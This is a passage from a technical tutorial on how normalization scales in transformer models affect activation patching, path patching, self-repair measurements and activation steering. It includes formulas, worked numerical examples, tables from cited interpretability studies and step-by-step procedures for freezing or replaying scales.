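2. Run the same prompt again with no alteration, but with the saved scales in place of the computed ones. Check that the logits match those of the first run.
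3. Make the ablation or patch and run the model with the saved scales.
4. Make the same ablation or patch and let the model recompute the scales.

The difference between the last two results is the part of the effect that depends on the scales changing. In activation patching, the saved scales should come from the prompt that receives the patch.

TransformerLens recomputes the scales in every forward pass unless the user overrides them at `hook_scale`. The first two steps take a few lines:

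```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

def replay(scale, hook):
    return cache[hook.name]

freeze = [(lambda name: name.endswith("hook_scale"), replay)]
check = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=freeze)
print((check - logits).abs().max())
```

The printed number should be close to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ran this kind of check on GPT-2 Small and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. A much larger difference may mean that the scales came from another prompt or were applied to the wrong layer.

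The check also passes if the hooks never run, because the model then computes the correct scales itself. Replaying the saved scales multiplied by 2 catches this mistake, since the logits should change if the hooks are running.

In a LayerNorm model, the best approach is to freeze only the divisor and let the model recompute the mean. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so freezing it has no benefit and can introduce an error. For example, suppose the stream is $(6,6,2,2)$, with a mean of 4, and we remove a component that wrote $(5,1,1,1)$. The remainder is $(1,5,1,1)$, with a mean of 2, so correct centring gives $(-1,3,-1,-1)$. Subtracting the old mean gives $(-3,1,-3,-3)$, which includes a uniform shift of $-2$ that LayerNorm would normally remove. If the software has already centred every component's output, both methods give the same result.

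Replaying recorded scales also requires a fixed text. Once the altered model generates a different token from the intact one, the recorded run has no scales for the tokens that follow, and the researcher has to run the intact model on the new text to get them.

### Isolating a path between two components

Activation patching lets a replaced output act through every later component. Path patching restricts its effect to chosen routes, such as the route from one attention head to the queries of another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to find the heads that GPT-2 Small uses on "John and Mary" prompts, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The replacement prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names.

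Isolating the path from a sender head to a receiver's query takes three steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by the one from the other prompt, and hold all the other heads at their original outputs. Save the receiver's query.
3. Run the original prompt again with only that query replaced, and let everything after the receiver respond.

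In the second step, the stream that reaches the receiver is a mixture. Most of it comes from the original prompt, and the sender's part comes from the other one. The receiver has to divide this mixture by something. If $r$ is the original stream, $\Delta$ is the change in it, and $W$ is the receiver's query matrix with the centring folded in, a recomputed scale $s'$ changes the query by

$$\frac{W(r+\Delta)}{s'} - \frac{Wr}{s} = \frac{W\Delta}{s'} + \left(\frac{1}{s'} - \frac{1}{s}\right) W r$$

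With the scale frozen at $s$, the change is $W\Delta/s$. The last term on the right doesn't depend on whether the receiver can read what the sender wrote. It lengthens or shortens the whole original query, which multiplies all of that query's attention scores by the same factor. For example, if a query has scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, the first token gets 88% of the attention. If the scale falls from 2.5 to 2, the scores become 2.5 and 0, and the first token gets 92%. The path then appears to affect attention even if the sender wrote nothing that the receiver's query uses.

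Wang and colleagues recompute the scale, since they don't intervene on the layer norms. They also let the MLPs between the sender and the receiver respond, and count those responses as part of the direct path. The "direct" effect they measure for a head on the logits therefore includes the responses of later MLPs and the change in the final scale.

The change in the final scale is probably a minor part of the result for the heads that matter most. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. If a patch lowers the final scale by 2%, rescaling alone raises that difference by about 0.07. This is small compared with the effect of a head that moves the name, but it could be most of the measured effect of a head that contributes almost nothing.

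### Mixtures of two texts

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. They copy every part of the computation that feeds more than one later part, until each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, the result is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

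The researcher runs the original text through the paths that are important under a hypothesis, and another text through all the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

The normalization before a head counts as part of that head. If a hypothesis claims that $f_1$ doesn't use the output of $f_0$, the input $x_3$ comes from the other text and $x_2$ from the original. $f_1$ then computes its scale from a mixture of the two, and that scale may not match the scale for either text. Each later part also reads its own copy, so one token can have several different scales where there was originally a single normalization.

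The scale of a mixture can be unusually large when one component normally cancels another. Suppose an embedding contributes a vector of length 5 and an early layer erases it by writing the opposite vector. If the layer's output instead comes from a text where its erasing vector is at right angles to this embedding, nothing cancels, and the sum has length about 7. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid some of these cases by using the same replacement text for all the unimportant paths, so the embedding and the layer's output still cancel if both their paths are unimportant.

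Recomputing the scale complicates the interpretation of one of their results. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they tested what determines the queries of two induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. A hypothesis scored 0% if it was no better than assuming the induction heads didn't matter, and 100% if it left the loss unchanged on every example. The hypothesis that the queries depend only on the current token's embedding scored 48.7%. Adding the paths that run from the same token through the first-layer heads raised the score to 72.6%.

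This suggests that the induction heads use information from those first-layer heads. But some of the gain could come from a more normal scale, because the added paths also make the mixture more like a real residual stream. Repeating both tests with the receiver's recorded scale would show how much of the gain comes from the scale.

### When path effects add up

With a frozen scale, patching several paths together changes a receiver's input by the sum of the changes from patching each path separately. Every sender's contribution is divided by the same recorded number, so changing one contribution does not affect the change from another.

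Take the stream $(3,4,12,0)$, whose scale is 6.5, and a receiver that reads the sum of the first two entries after RMSNorm. It reads $7/6.5$, or about 1.08. One sender wrote the 4, another wrote the 12, and both write zeros on the replacement prompt. Patching their paths changes the reading as follows:

| Path patched | Scale frozen | Scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the 4 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
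| Sender of the 12 | 0 | +1.72 |
| Sum of the two | −0.62 | +1.13 |
| Both at once | −0.62 | +0.92 |

The sums differ in the last column because each patch changes the scale that applies to the other. Removing the 4 changes the scale much more when the 12 is already gone from the stream.

The additivity holds only up to the receiver's query, key, value or preactivation. The attention softmax or MLP activation function that follows is nonlinear, so effects on the receiver's output needn't add up even with frozen scales. Effects also needn't add up if the path itself runs through an MLP, as it can in Wang and colleagues' method.

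Researchers who want to divide a receiver's input among its senders should therefore freeze the scale. If they recompute it, they have to patch a group of paths at the same time to find their joint effect.

### Self-repair through the final normalization

Wang and colleagues found a case of self-repair, in which the rest of a model makes up for an ablated component. When they knocked out all of the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name into the answer, other heads started copying it instead, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

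Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair for one head at a time as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{frozen share}$$

If a head loses its entire frozen share of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The researchers tested GPT-2 models, Pythia models and LLaMA-7B on text from The Pile. In most tests, they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation). Each head has a large share on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where its share was highest.

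Part of the repair comes from other components. Some MLP neurons normally counteract a head's output, and they do so less when the head is ablated. But Rushing and Nanda also found repair where no other component could have caused it. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of each layer read the same stream in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last layer's heads. Many of those heads in Pythia-1B still showed self-repair.

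They examined one such head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On its top 2% of tokens, the final scale fell in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation.

Even a small fall in the scale can matter. Zero ablation of another last-layer head in the same model shortened the residual stream by around 5%. Suppose a head has a frozen share of 1 in a logit that is 10 above the average logit, and removing the head lowers the scale by 5%. Rushing and Nanda's formula then gives a drop of 0.53 rather than 1, because the normalization offsets almost half of the loss. Zero ablating a head that supported the correct token sometimes even raised that token's logit.

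### How much of the repair is rescaling

When Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in earlier layers, they added up the changes in the frozen shares of all the later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. For many layers in most of the models, this remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's frozen share.

That figure is less precise than it looks, because Rushing and Nanda describe it in their introduction as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's share is 0.5, the total repair is 0.3, and normalization contributes 0.15, then that contribution is 30% of the share but 50% of the repair.

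The average also depends on how Rushing and Nanda treated extreme values. Dividing by a head's share can give a huge percentage when the share is small, so they set values above 100% to 100% and negative values to 0. If three of ten tokens had values of 200% and the other seven had −80%, the plain average would be 4%, but the capped average would be 30%. Rushing and Nanda say the result could partly mean that the normalization's repair exceeds the head's share in 30% of cases, and they treat the figure more as a sign that the effect exists than as a measurement of its size.

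The calculation also covers only the final scale. If an ablation changes the scale before a later attention layer, that layer's heads may respond differently, and the method counts this as repair by those heads. So the total influence of rescaling could be larger or smaller than the remainder suggests. Replaying the recorded scales at every normalization would include those earlier effects.

Averages also hide large differences between heads and between tokens. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found heads whose self-repair was clear on average but varied greatly from token to token. One head had sizeable frozen shares with no clear relation to how much the logit changed when they ablated it. The choice of ablation method also matters more for some heads than for others. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, replacing the output with zeros, averages or resampled outputs changed the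 scale by similar amounts, but for another, zeros had a much more extreme effect. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to ordinary ablation results.

### Testing whether backup heads are real

*Conditional Co-Ablation* used the replay procedure to check whether the heads that take over from the name movers are real backups or only look more important because of rescaling. The study first ablated each head in the intact model and measured the change in the output distribution. It then zeroed the outputs of the three name movers and ablated each of the other 141 heads again. A head's score was the increase in its effect. Wang and colleagues had already identified eight of the 141 as backups, so the study could check whether those eight scored highest. It repeated the test on four samples of 96 prompts.

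| Normalization | AUC | Mean growth, backups | Mean growth, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 0.941 | 0.076 | −0.001 |
| Scale frozen | 0.983 | 0.062 | −0.030 |
| Scale and mean frozen | 0.978 | not given | not given |

The backups kept most of their growth when the scale was frozen, so rescaling did not produce most of the backup signal. The AUC, which measures how well the scores separate backups from other heads, went up because freezing lowered average growth about twice as much in the other heads as in the backups.

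Negative growth means that ablating a head has less effect once the name movers are removed. This makes sense for heads that work through the name movers, such as those Wang and colleagues found to steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. When the model recomputes its scales, the general amplification probably hides some of this decrease.

Freezing the mean as well made little difference. The AUC was 0.978, slightly lower than with only the scale frozen, which fits the point that freezing the mean isn't needed and can only add error.

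Other measurements in the study also rule out rescaling as the main explanation. After the removal, the backups' combined contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Rescaling alone could produce this increase only if the final normalization scale fell to about a third of its original value. The combined contribution of the other remaining heads went from −0.77 to +0.39, and a change of scale can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. With the backups held at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

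The choice of replacement mattered almost as much as the choice of scale. With recomputed scales, replacing heads with their average output instead of zeros raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.974. One explanation may be that zeros change the stream's length most, as Rushing and Nanda found, but averages also preserve other information that later layers may need. The study didn't report results for average outputs with frozen scales, which would help separate the two explanations.

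This is strong evidence about one well-studied group of heads in one small model. Amplification could explain more of the backup behavior in a different circuit, so the control is worth repeating whenever someone claims to have found backups.

### Choosing a treatment for the scale

As with direct effects on the logits, recomputing the scales predicts how the altered model will behave, while freezing them isolates what one component passes to another. The difference between the two results measures the effect of rescaling. A third run that freezes only the final normalization separates the rescaling at the end from the effect of changed scales on later layers.

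The difference matters less when searching for a circuit because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, the search only has to decide which components belong in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large percentage error in their effects rarely changes whether they are included. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded, especially if self-repair varies a lot between them.

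Replaying scales is also risky, because the errors in input size described earlier can grow from layer to layer. If a layer's input is too short, the layer tends to write smaller vectors, which makes the stream even shorter relative to the next recorded scale. Later layers can then reach states that no real input would produce. The mismatch can be extreme at the first token, as in the GPT-2 Medium example, where removing one attention output left the next layer with an input at 14% of its normal size.

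The researcher can detect this by dividing the altered stream's own scale at each normalization by the recorded one. A ratio of 0.98 means the next layer receives an input about 2% too short, which is unlikely to matter much. At a ratio of 0.5, the layer's response may be a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour.

Recomputing the scale corrects the length of the input but not its direction, so an ordinary ablation can also produce unnatural states. Taking the replacement from a closely matched prompt helps with both problems. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completed with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the inputs of one attention head lowered this rate to 82.5%. When they instead replaced those inputs with ones from a prompt containing a different number, the rate was 88.0%, because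 the head still received the information that a number was there.

Researchers can also freeze the scale only where doing so helps answer their question. If they freeze only the final normalization's scale, no attention head or MLP receives an input of the wrong size. In path patching, they can freeze the scale for the receiver alone and let the model recompute every later scale.

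## Steering and the scale it changes

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while a model generates text, to push the text towards some topic, tone or behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got such vectors from pairs of short prompts. For example, they ran GPT-2 XL on "Anger" and on "Calm", subtracted the activations at layer 20, multiplied the difference by 10, and added it to the stream of a new prompt. The completions became angry and abusive. Later studies often average over many prompts or use the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. *the eiffel tower llama*, an introduction to steering with such features, gives the usual form, a normalized direction $\hat v$ times a coefficient $\alpha$:

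$$r' = r + \alpha \hat v$$

With a frozen scale, doubling $\alpha$ doubles what the next layer receives from the steering vector. In the real model, a longer steering vector also raises the scale that divides it.

### How the effect saturates

Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the token's own vector $r$ and $k$ times as long, so $k = \alpha/\|r\|$. (For LayerNorm, both vectors have to be centred first.) By Pythagoras, the stream becomes $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ times as long, and so does its scale. Apart from the learned weights, the next layer receives

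$$\frac{r'}{s'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\,\frac{r}{s} + \frac{k}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\,\sqrt{n}\,\hat v$$

The first term is the original content and the second is the steering term. The table gives their sizes relative to the length of a normalized vector:

| $k$ | Growth in scale | Original content | Steering term | Steering term, scale frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
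| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 10 |

The steering term cannot exceed 1. Raising $k$ from 1 to 3 makes it only a third larger but cuts the original content by more than half. Freezing the scale overstates the steering term by a factor of 1.41 at $k=1$ and 3.16 at $k=3$.

A frozen prediction overstates the original content by the same factor as the steering vector, so it gets their relative sizes right. At the final normalization, it ranks the tokens correctly (apart from the bias $\beta$) but overstates the model's confidence. At earlier normalizations, it gives the next layer an input vector that is too long.

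If the angle between the two vectors is $\phi$, the scale changes by a factor of

$$\frac{s'}{s} = \sqrt{1 + 2k\cos\phi + k^2}$$

Adding a vector that points exactly along the stream does not change the normalized vector at any strength, although a frozen calculation predicts that the reading grows by a factor of $1+k$. Adding a vector that points exactly against the stream also changes nothing until $k$ reaches 1, where the stream becomes zero. For larger $k$, the normalized vector has the opposite sign.

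Partial opposition is more common. If $\cos\phi = -0.5$, steering at $k=0.5$ removes the stream's component along the steering direction, an operation that *Angular Steering* (2025) calls directional ablation. This shortens the stream to 87% of its original length, so after normalization the remaining content reaches the next layer 15% stronger. At $k=1$, the scale returns to its original value. The same can happen when a researcher reverses a feature to test an attribution graph.

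### Why the strength should be relative to the norm

The formulas depend on $k$, but many papers report only $\alpha$. The same $\alpha$ gives a smaller $k$ at later layers because the stream's norm grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by a factor of about 4.9 between layers 5 and 41, so a vector with $k=3$ at layer 5 would have $k=0.61$ at layer 41. The steering term would fall from 0.95 to 0.52, and the original content would rise from 0.32 to 0.85. The forum post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* also argues that the relative size of the injection is what matters.

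Turner and colleagues tried the anger vector in Llama-1-13B with the same layer and coefficient as in GPT-2 XL, but it didn't make the completions angry. Their paper doesn't give the vector's relative norm in the Llama model, so the vector may have been too short there, or the direction itself may not have worked.

Several recent studies set the strength relative to the norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

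$$r' = r + k\,\|r\|\,\hat v$$

for each token, with $k$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, because one fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a fraction of the residual norm at the chosen layer. It points out that adding a raw difference of means makes the strength depend on the length of that difference as well as on the model. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps the original lengths, so that the data determine the baseline strength, but rescales the vectors to a common norm when it compares ways of extracting them. Raw lengths are fine for reproducing an experiment on one model, as long as the paper also gives the stream's norm.

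How well a layer average works depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through each model. Its coefficient of variation was 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B, so a fixed steering coefficient gives very different values of $k$ across prompts in Gemma.

The first token needs separate treatment under either method. If its norm is 35 times that of an ordinary token, a coefficient that gives $k=1$ for ordinary tokens gives only $k=0.03$ for the first. Scaling to each token's norm gives $k=1$ everywhere, which turns the first token's vector by 45 degrees and could disrupt the attention sink. Leaving the first token unsteered avoids this risk.

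Even a relative strength describes only the layer where the researcher adds the vector. The vector stays in the stream, but $k$ usually falls as later layers add their outputs. The same $k$ can also affect the text differently depending on the layer, since layers use a direction in different ways. Turner and colleagues found that a "Love" vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23.

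### Why strong steering damages fluency

Turner and colleagues used a vector for "Love" minus "Hate" to make models continue negative film reviews positively, and measured disfluency as the perplexity that another model assigned to the text:

| Model | Positive continuations | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, steered | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 41.7% | 6.1 |
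| LLaMA-3, steered | 66.9% | 15.2 |

Steering with sparse autoencoder features shows the same trade-off. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. As the steering coefficient increased, the score for producing the intended kind of question rose, exceeding 0.9 for four of the seven, but the score for fluency and format fell at large coefficients.

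Part of the damage comes from rescaling. Suppose a suitable next word has a logit 4 higher than an unsuitable one, which gives it a probability of 98% if these are the only two candidates. Let $k$ be the steering vector's strength relative to the stream at the final normalization. If the vector is at right angles to both the stream and the direction that reads out the logit difference, the difference falls to 2.8 at $k=1$ and 1.3 at $k=3$. The probability falls to 94% and 78%, although the vector itself adds nothing to the difference before rescaling.

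The added direction itself does damage by promoting words that don't fit the sentence. It can also change what later heads and MLPs do. At $k=0.1$ the original content loses only 0.5% of its strength, so any serious damage at that value would probably come from the added direction.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens at the extremes. They first analysed a simplified model without normalization and proved that weak steering raises its average loss in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Rescaling therefore isn't necessary for steering to do harm. For a transformer with normalization, they proved that steering every token ever more strongly takes the logits to a limit:

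$$\text{logit}_w \to \text{LN}(\hat v) \cdot U_w$$

Later layers receive normalized inputs, so their outputs stay bounded while the steering vector grows without limit. Eventually the prediction depends only on the steering direction. In tests on eleven language models, the loss was lowest near $\alpha=0$, rose on both sides, and levelled off at large strengths, as the theory predicts. It levelled off because the prompt by then had almost no effect on the prediction.

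This limit doesn't apply when most tokens are unsteered. With the anger vector, Turner and colleagues changed only two tokens near the start of the prompt. The vector was nearly ten times as long as the stream, and they estimated that it made up around 90% of the stream after LayerNorm. If the two were at right angles, the original content would shrink to a tenth of its former size, and the steering term would have 99% of the squared length. The later tokens kept their own content, which may explain why the text stayed coherent. When Turner and colleagues tried steering the last prompt token, the syntax reliably broke.

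They also added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, they saw no clear change in the text. At 10, the output changed noticeably but was about as coherent as before. A random vector in 1,600 dimensions is almost at right angles to the stream, so it shrinks the original content nearly as the formula predicts. The shrinkage therefore did little harm at those few tokens, but the result doesn't show that the same would be true if it were applied at every token.

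In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva held the scale constant and changed only direction. They steered each token to a fixed angle with the concept vector, then turned the rest of the token's content towards another direction without changing its length. Perplexity rose in almost every case. Random directions did the least harm, and directions in which the model's activations vary a lot did the most. So disturbing a token's other content does damage even when neither the normalization scale nor the strength of the concept changes.

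Researchers could also test the rescaling separately by applying the steered run's final normalization scale to an unsteered run. This weakens the original content without adding a steering vector.

### Does preserving the norm help?

If a longer stream causes damage, an obvious remedy is to restore its original length. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) dates methods that rotate the stream, rather than lengthen it, to 2024. *Angular Steering* rotates the part of the stream that lies in a fixed plane, and *Selective Steering* (2026) does this only at chosen layers. This rotation leaves everything outside the plane at full strength, but the steering term can't be longer than the part of the stream that was already in the plane.

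Spherical Steering instead turns the whole vector towards the concept direction until their cosine reaches a target $\gamma$. Adding a vector can reach the same angle with the coefficient

$$\alpha = \|r\|\left(\frac{\gamma \sin\phi}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \cos\phi\right)$$

which Aparin and Gaintseva calculate for each token. If the vectors start at right angles, $\gamma = 0.7$ requires $k = 0.98$. The next layer's normalized input is then identical under the two methods, with the original content at 71% of its former strength. Preserving the norm doesn't prevent this loss. It only changes how large the stream is compared with what later layers add to it.

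Aparin and Gaintseva compared the methods on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found little difference between adding a fixed vector and adding it and then restoring the original norm. When they steered each token to the same angle, strictly preserving the norm at high strengths raised perplexity and often lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. At $\gamma=0.7$, making the rotated stream 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 but changed the steering results by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They tested no larger increase, so the best length could be greater.

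They suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for the rest of the context. But the next layer receives the same normalized input at either length, so the benefit must come from how later outputs combine with the stream. Later layers may cancel earlier vectors by writing their opposites. Rotation has already shrunk those vectors, so the cancellation may overshoot, and a longer stream would partly correct this. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

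*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a "consistent and sizeable benefit" from restoring the norm together with limiting how far the stream can move along the steering direction. The study tested the two measures only together, so the benefit may come mostly from the limit. Overall, the evidence doesn't support preserving the norm as a general rule, but preserving it is worth testing as one setting, alongside a modest increase in length.

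### A procedure for steering experiments

1. Measure the stream's norm at the chosen layer on text similar to what the model will generate. Record first tokens separately, and centre the vectors if the model uses LayerNorm.
2. Scale the direction to length 1 and multiply it by $k\|r\|$ for each steered token. Values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 cover the range from almost no rescaling to a substantial amount.
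3. Let the model recompute every later scale. Save the ratio of each steered scale to the unsteered one on the same text, and check the first ratio against the formula with $\cos\phi$.
4. Repeat the run with several random vectors of the same length at the same tokens. If the steering vector changes the scale by a different amount because it isn't at right angles to the stream, add a second set of random vectors with lengths that match the change in scale.
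5. Measure both the intended behaviour and the fluency. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that gives the strongest effect within an acceptable loss of quality.
6. Report $k$, the layer, the steered tokens and the scale ratios, along with the results for the random vectors.

If random vectors reduce fluency as much as the steering vector, the damage isn't specific to the concept. It could come from the rescaling or from the disturbance of later layers, and the run with the replayed final scale can help separate these two causes. If only the steering vector does damage at a matched scale, the cause is its direction, and restoring the norm is unlikely to fix it.
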